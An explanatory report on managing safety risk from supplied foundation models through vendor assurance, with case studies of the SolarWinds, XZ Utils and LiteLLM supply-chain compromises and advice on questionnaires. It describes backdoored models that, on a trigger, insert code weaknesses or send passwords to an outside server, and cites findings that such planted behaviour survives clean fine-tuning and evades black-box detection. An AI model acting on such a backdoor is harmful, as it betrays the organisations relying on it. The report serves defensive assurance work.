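# Managing safety risk from supplied foundation models through vendor assurance

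## What a buyer takes on with a supplied foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other companies build products on. Most organisations that depend on one had no part in training it. They buy a product from a vendor, which may have obtained the model from a developer the buyer never deals with. Vendor assurance, also known as third-party risk management, is how a buyer gains justified confidence in a supplier and its product. Holland & Hart's *AI Vendor Risk*, a law firm's guide, lists its established parts: security questionnaires, outside audits and certificates, contract terms on data and security, audit rights and periodic reassessment. Companies developed these tools for data handling and conventional software. Foundation models are harder to assess because their behaviour comes from training, and nobody, including the developer,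 can determine that behaviour by inspecting the model file.

Suppose a bank buys a coding assistant that reads the bank's source code, edits files and runs commands. The vendor started with an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The vendor then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a narrower body of data. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned model. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, so the original model's developer and the hosting company are fourth parties, or suppliers to the bank's supplier.

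The bank is hypothetical, but this kind of arrangement is common. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a commercial coding model that the company built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### From training data to product

The developer gathers text and code, much of it from the public web, filters it and trains the base model on what is left. It can inspect this material in principle, but there is far too much to read. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that developers had already used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Outsiders also have some influence over the training data, since anyone can publish a page that a developer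 later collects. Developers often release weights without the data, so the bank's vendor starts with a model whose training data it cannot check.

Fine-tuning is the vendor's own step in the supply chain, and it can change a model a great deal. Cursor first continued the general training of Kimi K2.5 on a large mix of data, most of it code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. During this work, the model developed habits the engineers had not asked for, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. The engineers caught these habits because they were watching for them and the habits were visible. Cursor says it chose the base model for its coding knowledge, its ability to track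 a program's state, its fit to Cursor's own code and its performance in service. Those criteria are sensible for a product team, but none of them screens for hidden behaviour.

The hosting company can alter the model's behaviour without changing the vendor's file. Hosts commonly quantise the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the quantised model keeps its old name, though its outputs can differ measurably. A routing rule can also send the bank's requests to another version, and a developer that hosts its own model can replace it outright. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of recognising primes fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and customers had no earlier version to return to.

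Finally, the vendor turns the model into a product by adding standing instructions, tools, document search and filters that block or rewrite some outputs, so the outputs the bank sees may differ considerably from the bare model's. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an enterprise that deploys someone else's model usually has the logs, the prompts and the records of tool use, but not the weights or the training data. A bank that buys a finished product may have less, because the vendor can withhold the standing instructions and some of the logs.

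All of this runs on ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a reference set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems pulled in 11,508 packages, totaling about 392 million lines of code. Buyers already have methods for dealing with this software, though imperfect ones.

### How a flaw in the base model reaches many products

Fine-tuning adjusts the developer's weights but may do little to change behaviour that the new data never exercises. That behaviour can pass into the vendor's model and into every other product with the same base. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) began with 2,975 models used directly by applications on the public repository Hugging Face. Following fine-tuning links from those models in both directions brought the total to 109,211. They found that many applications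 reuse the same popular models, which means that two competing assistants a buyer is considering may share a flaw. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that a bias or vulnerability in a widely shared dataset may also spread through a whole ecosystem.

It is less clear how much carries over. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much discussion of well-behaved or badly behaved AI a model saw in its initial training, then gave every version the same later training. After both stages, the version with extra examples of good behaviour acted against its intended values in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for the ordinary version, so later training had not removed the effect of the early data. Yet the version that saw extra discussion of bad behaviour also acted against its intended values less often than the ordinary one, which would not be expected if models simply inherited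 the behaviour described in their training data. Findings on social bias are also mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases in a base model can carry over when a company adapts it through written instructions alone, whereas earlier studies, mostly of an older type of model, had found no significant transfer through fine-tuning.

The evidence is clearer for deliberately planted behaviour. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such behaviour in a base model could survive fine-tuning on clean data.

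A vendor may answer that most of the model is its own work. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that, according to Lee Robinson of Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing effort behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Because that figure measures effort, the bank cannot use it to work out which of the base model's behaviours the other three quarters replaced.

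### Behavioural risk and three test cases

Behavioural risk is the risk that a model acts harmfully in some conditions, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model or program that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The model otherwise works normally, so casual use is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Three versions of the bank's problem serve as test cases for every tool of vendor assurance.

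In test case A, the model has a harmful flaw that nobody intended or knows about. For example, the assistant might leave out a permission check whenever it edits code in an old in-house framework. Even if the vendor answers every question honestly, the bank won't learn about the flaw, because the vendor doesn't know about it either.

Test case B is a planted backdoor. When the trigger appears in a file, the assistant inserts a weakness or sends a password to an outside server. The backdoor may come from an outsider who slipped material into the training data, an employee of the developer or the vendor, or the developer itself. If an outsider planted it, the developer believes its own assurances, but they are wrong. The developer's signature on the file is genuine even if the developer planted the backdoor, so the signature does not protect the bank in that case.

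Test case C concerns a relevant fact that the vendor knows and leaves out, such as an internal test in which fine-tuning weakened the model's refusal to run dangerous commands. The identity of the base model can also be such a fact. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery, while eWeek credits users who spotted references to the name. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The Decoder adds that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks, which hosted the model, so a customer who asked only about Cursor would have missed two other companies in the supply chain. Omitting a fact from a launch post is less serious than giving a false answer to a customer who asks, but it shows that a vendor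 can leave out a relevant fact without elaborate concealment. A vendor that discloses the base model may still leave other facts undisclosed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names Kimi as the starting point for the successor, Composer 2.5, but lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

### The assurance cycle

Banks have a well-developed routine for managing suppliers. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US bank regulators, sets out a life cycle of planning, due diligence, contracting, monitoring and termination. The buyer ranks its suppliers by importance, questions them and verifies their answers. Handing an activity to a supplier does not reduce the bank's responsibility for it.

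An activity's ranking determines how much effort the rest of the process deserves. The regulators regard an activity as critical if, for example, a supplier's failure could expose the bank to significant risk or the activity has significant effects on customers. An assistant belongs near the top of the list if it can change payment software, but not if it is confined to drafting throwaway test scripts.

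Buyers usually ask through a questionnaire, a standard list of questions about the supplier's security, data handling and, more recently, use of AI. *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (Schwenger, 2024) warned that the usual questionnaires might not cover whether a product contained a language model. Many suppliers also offer an attestation, a signed statement by the supplier or an auditor that something is true. A certificate is an attestation from an outside body that the supplier meets a published standard. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's security controls, and a Type II report covers how those controls worked over a period.

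To verify what it has bought, a buyer can ask for a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts of a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models, datasets and training processes. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so two parties can use it to check that their copies are identical. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, describes model signing as a cryptographic process that creates a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. Lineage is the record of which earlier models and datasets a model was made from. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model does, and the developer, outside specialists or the buyer can run them.

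The contract makes the vendor's answers binding and gives the buyer rights to information, audit and exit. After approval, the bank monitors the model by reviewing logs, repeating tests and asking about changes.

The regulators also foresee that a supplier may be unwilling or unable to share information. They advise the bank to document the gap, understand the risk it leaves, and then look for other evidence, add controls or consider another supplier. Buyers of foundation models are in this situation more often than not.

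### Three kinds of claim

The documents in a vendor's file support three kinds of claim. Some support claims about the organisation, that the vendor controls who can log in, trains its staff and reports breaches. Others support claims about identity, that the model file is the one the developer released and that it descends from the stated base model. The rest support claims about behaviour, for example that the assistant does not insert weaknesses into code. The bank most wants to know about behaviour, but much of the paperwork it receives supports the other two kinds of claim.

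Evidence about the organisation is a weak guide to how its model behaves, because a careful company can ship a model with a flaw it has never seen. The SOC 2 report may be accurate in every line even if test case A is present in the product. The report is of some use for test case B, because weak security makes it easier for an outsider to tamper with the weights, but that is only one of the ways test case B could arise.

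Identity evidence has a similar limit. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artefacts such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained models, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. An independent party can sometimes check conventional software by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. This check is not possible for a model, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with valid paperwork. SLSA, a widely used scheme for attesting how software was built, has a further restriction. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, its levels cover a single build and place no requirements on the components that went into it. The vendor's build could therefore earn a high level even if nobody had examined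 the base model.

Signatures are still useful. Google (2023) argued that they make it possible to detect a tampered copy that someone passes off as a known model, which is a real attack. Their advocates generally don't claim more than that. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating provenance records or bills of materials as proof that a system is safe, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing such records, acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate validation.

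Behavioural tests are weak evidence of a model's identity. A good result applies to the version tested, under the settings used at the time. If the host has since quantised the model or the vendor has retrained it, the bank has evidence about a related model rather than the one its assistant now uses. The bank needs the identity check to link the test result to the model in use.

### What each form of access allows

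Which claims a buyer can check for itself depends on what it holds.

| What the buyer holds | What it can see or change | Checks it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The whole model file, which it can run, probe and retrain | Comparing hashes and signatures; unlimited test prompts; examining activity inside the model; retraining to draw out hidden behaviour | The training data, unless released; proof of how the developer made the file |
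| Developer's interface | Inputs, outputs and some settings; sometimes the probabilities behind each word | Test prompts within usage limits; repeating tests to detect change | The weights; independent proof of which version is answering |
| Finished product | Its own inputs, the outputs, and whatever logs the vendor provides | Tests in the bank's own setting; review of logs and tool use | The model apart from the vendor's instructions and filters; often the name of the base model |

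Researchers call access to a model's inputs and outputs alone "black-box" and full access to its internals "white-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. White-box access allows more kinds of tests and can expose behaviour that prompting misses.

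A buyer who has a model's weights will not necessarily use them well. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a realistic defender has downloaded a model from a public repository but can only prompt it and read the answers. That person has the weights but lacks the original model to compare them with, and probably lacks the expertise to use them.

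The bank in the example has the finished product, but the vendor and its host hold the fine-tuned weights, so the bank needs the vendor's cooperation to run white-box tests on the assistant. The bank could download and examine the developer's open-weight base, which might well be worth doing, but the vendor's training has since changed the model that writes the bank's code. The bank also needs the vendor's cooperation for what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to source code, training data and internal test results. Even specialist evaluators of the leading developers' models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

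## Why supplier checks missed past software compromises

Buyers of conventional software have long depended on their suppliers' cooperation, much as the bank does with its coding assistant. Attackers exploit this by tampering with a product before it reaches customers, which is known as a supply chain compromise. Three of these attacks, on SolarWinds in 2020, XZ Utils in 2024 and LiteLLM in 2026, are documented in enough public detail to work out what a careful buyer would have asked, what the supplier would have answered, and whether a more truthful answer would have helped.

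### SolarWinds: malicious code in official builds

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Attackers, widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into its systems and targeted its main product, Orion. In November 2019 they added harmless code to Orion builds, the finished programs compiled from its source code, to test whether anyone would notice, and nobody did. From February 2020 they added malicious code to three builds, which SolarWinds signed and sent to nearly 18,000 customers as routine updates. The code gave the attackers a way into customers' networks, and they went further into about 100 of them.

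Much of the public record comes from a lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought against SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. A buyer at the time would have asked whether the company followed a recognised security framework, tested its products before release, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), SolarWinds employees regularly answered such questions by sending customers a link to a "Security Statement" on the company's website. In that statement, SolarWinds claimed to do all four.

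The SEC alleged that the claims were false. Its best-known evidence is an internal review from September 2019, which compared the company's practices with 325 security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. The reviewers found a practice in place for 21 controls and none for 198. The remaining 106 needed further review.

SolarWinds denied the allegations. It said the review was a preliminary self-assessment against a different NIST standard from the one named in the Security Statement, and that the review covered only a small group of products, none of which the attack affected. If that is right, the figure of 21 is weak evidence about Orion.

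No court decided whether the SEC's allegations about SolarWinds' Security Statement were true. Tannenbaum and Rudawski, partners at the law firm A&O Shearman, recount the case in *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue those about access controls and passwords in the Security Statement. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The SEC later acknowledged, in a joint statement of facts, that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the Security Statement, including password rules and security testing. In November 2025 it dropped the case permanently. The SEC (2025) described this as an exercise of its discretion, so the dismissal does not show that the allegations were wrong.

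Both sides may be partly right, because a company can have a practice without applying it everywhere. The SEC alleges that in November 2019 an outside researcher found the password to the company's update server, "solarwinds123", on a public website. It also alleges that in 2020 one component of Orion was not going through the company's secure development process, which Brown confirmed under oath. If a customer had asked whether SolarWinds had a password policy and a secure development process, the company could truthfully have said yes to both.

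More complete answers would have helped a buyer judge the risk. A bank that knew about weak access controls might have chosen another product or restricted Orion's internet access. But those answers would not have exposed the inserted code, because SolarWinds did not know it was there. Reviews done before February 2020 could not have found it either, because Orion did not yet contain it. The company's security testing was also poorly suited to finding it, because such testing mostly looks for mistakes in the code that engineers write, and the attackers made their change during the build. A more useful question would have been whether SolarWinds could prove that the program it shipped matched the source code its engineers had reviewed, though few commercial vendors could have proved this in 2020.

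Customers were the first to notice something wrong. In June 2020 a US government agency told SolarWinds that Orion was trying to contact unknown websites. The agency had installed the software but, according to the SEC, was still deciding whether to buy it. SolarWinds investigated but did not find the cause. A cybersecurity firm reported similar activity in October. In December another customer, the security company FireEye, traced an attack on its own network to Orion, took the program apart and found the malicious code within days.

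The SEC alleges that on a call in November 2020, the firm that had reported the October incident asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave this way before, and that a SolarWinds employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." If the employee had told the truth, the firm would have learned that the problem extended beyond its own network, and the compromise might have been discovered sooner. No standard questionnaire contained the firm's question, and the firm could ask it only because it had been monitoring Orion's behavior.

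### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions. The following year, several accounts that now look like accomplices complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Tan became a maintainer, did ordinary work for more than a year, and released two versions containing a backdoor in February and March 2024. On some systems the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular cryptographic key run commands through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely.

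XZ Utils had no vendor to send a questionnaire to. An organisation that paid for Linux had a contract with the company that packaged it, and XZ Utils was one of thousands of components in that package. The buyer could have asked the company whether it kept a list of components, scanned them for known vulnerabilities and checked signatures on new releases. The company could have truthfully answered yes to all three and still missed the backdoor. The list would have shown the correct version, and the scan would have found nothing because nobody had yet reported the backdoor. The signature was valid because Tan was entitled to sign releases.

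A more thorough buyer might have looked at the health of the project, for example by counting its active maintainers. By that measure XZ Utils had improved, since it now had two maintainers instead of one overworked volunteer. If asked, Collin would presumably have vouched for Tan in good faith.

Reading the public source code might not have been enough either. Tan had disguised the malicious material as test data, and a script needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged release. Comparing the package with the public code would have revealed the extra script, but such differences were common, and harmless, in projects packaged the same way. Tan had also persuaded the operators of a free Google testing service to switch off a feature that might have interfered with the backdoor.

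Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring performance on a test version of Linux, not while auditing XZ Utils. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He remembered some odd errors from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. He later said that the discovery had required a lot of coincidences. The backdoored versions had mostly reached test and frequently updated editions of Linux, so few organisations were running them on important systems.

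### LiteLLM: a certified supplier and its security scanner

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. TechInformed reported that developers downloaded it nearly 3.5 million times in one day in late March 2026. The bank's vendor could easily be using LiteLLM or something similar. A gateway is an attractive target because it often runs alongside passwords and keys for other services.

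LiteLLM would have looked like a good supplier on paper. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. If a buyer had asked whether the company scanned its software for vulnerabilities, it could have truthfully said yes.

The attackers got in through the scanner. On 19 March, they published malicious versions of Trivy, a free scanner that the security company Aqua maintains. LiteLLM's release process did not pin Trivy to one exact, known version. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that they believe a compromised copy ran during a scan. The scan shared an environment with the passwords for publishing releases, so the attackers could steal them. On 24 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious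 versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python software. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines they ran on and sent them to an outside server.

An honest questionnaire or a careful certificate would have had little chance of catching the LiteLLM compromise, because the Trivy scanner had been compromised only five days earlier. A SOC 2 report covers a past period, so even an impeccable one would not have shown what Trivy contained that week. The value of LiteLLM's certificates was also in question, since Delve, the firm that reportedly handled its certification, was denying accusations of issuing fake reports.

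A flaw in the malware led to its discovery. *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, explains that the malicious code accidentally launched endless copies of itself and crashed users' machines. TechInformed credits the discovery to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, which said it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Without the flaw, the malware might have kept stealing passwords for much longer.

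It is not entirely clear how long customers were exposed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the period before PyPI blocked the packages at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026), which issues cyber alerts for the English health service, gives start and end times about three hours apart. A customer that searched its records only for the shorter period could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM advised customers to check a longer period, ending at 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

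Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe because the image used pinned versions of its components and did not draw on the compromised packages. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM was also safe. Comparing the bad releases with the company's public source code would have exposed them, because the attackers had bypassed the normal release process and left that code untouched.

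LiteLLM strengthened its release process in response. To address the weakness that the attackers had exploited in March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign releases so that users could verify that a release came from the company, even if someone stole its publishing passwords again.

In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time taking over its release process. LiteLLM states in its collected incident reports, *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026), that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the problem to an access key that an employee had accidentally made public in May. The company noticed, removed the file containing the key and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to obtain the access rights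 of two engineers and the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories.

LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. Days before the attack, it relaxed that rule so that it could publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could then start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. A reviewer who examined the company in September could have accurately recorded the stricter rule. That rule might not have stopped the attacker, who according to Jensen and Wang had enough power to remove it, but removing it would have left more evidence in the company's logs.

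The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded it about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key. That makes the key harder to steal, but the October attacker did not need to steal it because the company's own system supplied the signature.

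### Sorting the causes

Six causes account for most of what the checks missed. Several operated together in each case.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What could have helped a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | SolarWinds allegedly told a customer that it had not seen similar activity | Records that support an answer; contact with other customers |
| True answers to the wrong question | SolarWinds tested its products; LiteLLM scanned its software | Evidence that the shipped program matches the reviewed source code |
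| Supplier ignorance | SolarWinds, Collin and LiteLLM did not know that their releases were malicious | Independent tests; monitoring of what the product does |
| Fourth parties | Linux suppliers relied on XZ Utils; LiteLLM relied on Trivy | A list that includes build tools; pinned versions |
| Stale reviews | LiteLLM relaxed its release rule days before the October attack | Prompt notice when a supplier weakens an important control |
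| Valid signatures on bad builds | SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM in October | Tight limits on who can release; an independent build to compare |

Every case involved supplier ignorance, but only the SolarWinds case includes evidence of false answers, and that evidence consists of SEC allegations never proved at trial. This suggests that a buyer who focuses only on getting suppliers to answer honestly would leave much of the problem unsolved. However, lies leave little public evidence. The SolarWinds messages came to light only because a regulator could demand them, and other companies may have had similar conversations that never became public.

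False answers can also delay the discovery of a compromise. According to the SEC, Brown told colleagues that he had described partly fixed problems as fixed so that a customer would go ahead with a purchase. A customer who knew the problems remained could have asked for a repair or watched the product more closely. Knowing a supplier's weak points helps a buyer choose where to look for a compromise, even if the supplier doesn't know of one.

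Pinning versions would have protected many LiteLLM users, but a buyer that stays on an old version also misses security fixes. For their own components, Dholakia and Jaff instead proposed a waiting period before adopting each new version. This gives others time to discover a problem, but it works only if someone else installs the new version and watches for problems. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he was running software that more cautious organisations had not yet adopted.

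Signature checks have a similar limit. They can reveal changes made after the supplier signed a program, but in three of the four attacks the malicious code was already there when the supplier signed it. A signature check would have helped against the March upload to PyPI if LiteLLM had been signing those packages at the time. Whether the check could work depended on the attackers' method, and a buyer choosing checks in advance would not have known which method to expect.

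### Who noticed first

In the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and March LiteLLM cases, users noticed strange behaviour before the supplier knew what was wrong. The October attack fits this pattern less clearly. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM learned of the malicious release a little over an hour after publication, but they do not identify what alerted it. There had been earlier signs. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, reports that automated jobs designed to steal secrets had run in the company's repository well before the release.

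People can notice a symptom without finding its cause. The government agency saw Orion contacting unknown websites six months before FireEye found the malicious code. FireEye had specialists who could take the program apart, and Freund was an experienced engineer who kept investigating a delay that most people would have ignored. LiteLLM's users had an easier task because their computers crashed. A bank that relies on its staff to notice problems therefore needs people who can investigate an odd report and a supplier that will take it seriously.

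Luck also played a large part in these discoveries. Freund happened to be measuring performance, and the LiteLLM attackers made a programming mistake. Better attackers would have produced fewer symptoms, and compromises that nobody noticed are missing from the record, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy attacks and attentive users.

Cases that good checks prevented are also missing. Buyers rarely publicize their decision to reject a careless supplier, and nobody can tell whether that supplier would have been attacked. These three cases therefore cannot show how often vendor assurance works, though the reports on them describe a few partial successes. In October, for instance, restrictions on LiteLLM's release repository blocked the attacker's first attempt to redirect a release. The attacker then had to use the owner's powers to switch the restrictions off, which raised the risk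 of detection, although nobody noticed in time.

Broader statistics do not fill this gap. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report found third-party involvement in 48% of the breaches it analysed, and such breaches had risen 60% in a year. Verizon counts cases in which attackers got in through a supplier, as in the SolarWinds compromise, but also cases in which a supplier merely held data that someone exposed. The 48% figure therefore does not show that suppliers caused nearly half of all breaches. Verizon also relies on incidents that somebody detected and reported, and it did not record which victims had reviewed their suppliers beforehand.

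Verizon's figure is a good reason to take suppliers seriously, but it is not evidence that questionnaires reduce breaches. It is also weak evidence about how AI models behave. If the bank's assistant left out a permission check and nobody exploited the mistake, no data would leak and Verizon would not record a breach.

### From code to weights

All six causes can arise with a supplied model. The bank's vendor might give a false answer about its tests, or a true answer about its office security that has no bearing on the assistant's behaviour. Either fourth party, the base model's developer or the hosting company, could make a change after the bank's review. The vendor could also sign a model that already contained a backdoor. The old software risks remain because the assistant still needs ordinary programs to run, possibly including a gateway like LiteLLM.

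Supplier ignorance is likely to be a bigger problem with models than with other software. The past software compromises were all deliberate, so they most resemble test case B, the planted backdoor. Test case A is a flaw nobody intended, so there is no attacker who might make a mistake and no stolen password to trace.

The largest difference is what investigators can do once they suspect a problem. A specialist can follow the instructions in conventional code, though they are often hard to read and thousands of customers installed Orion without reading any of its code. When FireEye suspected Orion, it could trace the problem to the part of the program responsible. Freund could trace a slow login to a particular library. In both cases, others could examine the same code and confirm the finding.

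Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Researchers can study activity inside a model and sometimes connect it to particular behaviour, but this is far less certain than following a program's instructions. An investigator who has seen one harmful output may still be unable to work out what triggered it or what the model would do under other conditions.

Comparison with a clean copy is also less useful for models than for software. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked older releases by comparing each one with the corresponding version of its source code, and any unexplained difference would have been suspicious. If the bank's vendor compared its fine-tuned model with the original, it would expect many differences, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The comparison would not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and it would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the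 original.

Models may also give users fewer clues. The XZ Utils backdoor slowed down logins because it made the computer do extra work. A language model does about as much calculation to write an unsafe line of code as a safe one, so a backdoor need not cause any delay. A missing permission check also looks like an ordinary programming mistake, so the bank's engineers might correct it without suspecting the model. But if the assistant tried to send a password to an outside server, the bank could still see the connection in its network records, just as the government agency saw Orion contacting unknown websites.

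It is also harder to confirm that a model has been repaired. Once investigators had identified the malicious LiteLLM packages, the company could publish the name of a suspicious file and the addresses of the attackers' servers. Customers could search their systems for these, delete the two bad versions and return to version 1.82.6. The bank's vendor could withdraw its latest model, but if the flaw came from the base model, every earlier version of the assistant built on that base might have it too. The vendor could try to train the behaviour away, but it would have to rely on tests to judge whether the behaviour had gone or only become harder to trigger.

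## Questionnaires and certificates: what to ask and how far to believe the answers

Before the bank tests the coding assistant, it usually sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for its certificates. Both take little effort, and a bank with hundreds of suppliers can use the same process for all of them. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk. Of these, 84% worked for organisations that used questionnaires and 69% for organisations that reviewed suppliers' documents. For 12%, questionnaires were the only method.

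### The standard question sets

Many buyers start from one of two published questionnaires. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), a large library of questions on security, privacy and related subjects. Buyers select the questions they need, and a shorter version called SIG Lite is also available. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud services. A vendor can complete the CAIQ once and publish its answers for all customers.

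The Alliance also has an AI version of the CAIQ, based on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of recommended controls that it published in 2025. The matrix adds model security to the older subjects, which brings the questions closer to the bank's problem. But as in the original, the questions are mainly about whether the vendor has a policy or process. A vendor can truthfully say that it documents its models even if the documents omit an alarming test result.

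An article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, criticises SIG and CAIQ for relying on generic yes-or-no questions about a vendor's overall security. It argues that buyers should ask about the risk created by their own use of the product. Its authors founded a company that sells software for this, so they have an interest in the criticism. The article is also a little harsh on the CAIQ, which gives vendors space to explain their answers. Still, its main point applies to the bank, because a standard form has much the same questions for an assistant that edits payment software as for one that drafts throwaway scripts.

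The bank can combine a standard form with its own questions. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute found that about 17% of programmes used a standard set of questions unchanged, about 42% had edited one, and another 42% said they had written their own.

### Five questions worth rewriting

A question is weak if careful and careless vendors can both truthfully answer yes. The bank can often fix this by asking for something a careless vendor would struggle to produce.

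| Yes-or-no question | Why a truthful "yes" may not help | Request for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do you assess the suppliers of your AI models? | The vendor may have checked the hosting company's finances and nothing about the model | Which base model and version does the assistant use, who developed it and who hosts it? What did you check before choosing it? |
| Do you test your models for safety? | The tests may predate fine-tuning or cover only offensive language | Which tests did you run after fine-tuning, and on which version? Send all the results, beside the base model's results on the same tests. |
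| Do you protect your models from tampering? | Almost any password counts as protection | Who could change the weights, training data or standing instructions during the past year? Send the record of the latest change and its approval. |
| Do you have a process for AI incidents? | The vendor may never have used it | Describe the three most recent cases in which the assistant did something harmful or unexpected. How did you find out, and what did you change? |
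| Do you tell customers about significant changes? | The vendor decides what is significant | List every change to the model, host, numerical precision and instructions in the past six months, and the date you told customers. |

Asking for the base model's results makes the request for tests much more useful. Suppose the base model refused 97 of 100 dangerous commands and the vendor's fine-tuned version refused 81. If the vendor sent only its own result, it could present 81 as a good score. With both figures, the bank would see that the vendor's fine-tuning had made the assistant less safe, and it could ask why.

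The form should also let the vendor answer "we did not test this" without automatically failing. Otherwise the vendor has a reason to present a related test as if it answered the question. An admitted gap also shows the bank's own testers where to start.

Requests like these take both sides more work than tick-box questions. The vendor may regard its test results as confidential, in which case it could show them to the bank's specialists in a meeting without handing over copies. The bank also needs someone who can understand what the vendor provides. In the 2020 survey, the median team had two full-time staff, and the typical programme assessed about 50 vendors a year per full-time staff member. A team of that size can't study fine-tuning results from every supplier.

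RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute found that whether a team felt adequately staffed was linked to its number of high-impact vendors per employee, but not to its total number of vendors per employee. Teams that always felt adequately staffed had about six high-impact vendors for each employee, while teams that never did had about 33. A bank could therefore send most suppliers the short form and request evidence only from the few whose failure would hurt it badly, including the supplier of an assistant with access to payment code.

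### What buyers think of the answers

Buyers generally do not trust the questionnaires they collect. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute report that in 81% of programmes, at least three quarters of vendors claimed to meet every requirement. Only 34% of respondents believed vendors' answers, and 14% were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. Respondents were no more likely to believe the answers to long questionnaires than to short ones.

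These figures need some care because RiskRecon sells security ratings, which it calculates from outside a vendor's systems and promotes as better evidence than questionnaires. Many of the respondents had also attended its workshops. The 81% figure is ambiguous, because the summary of the same survey describes it as the share of programmes that rarely require vendors to fix anything. A programme might rarely demand fixes because its vendors report no problems, or because it notices problems and lets them pass. The survey also doesn't show how many answers were false, since it measured buyers' suspicion and nobody checked the vendors.

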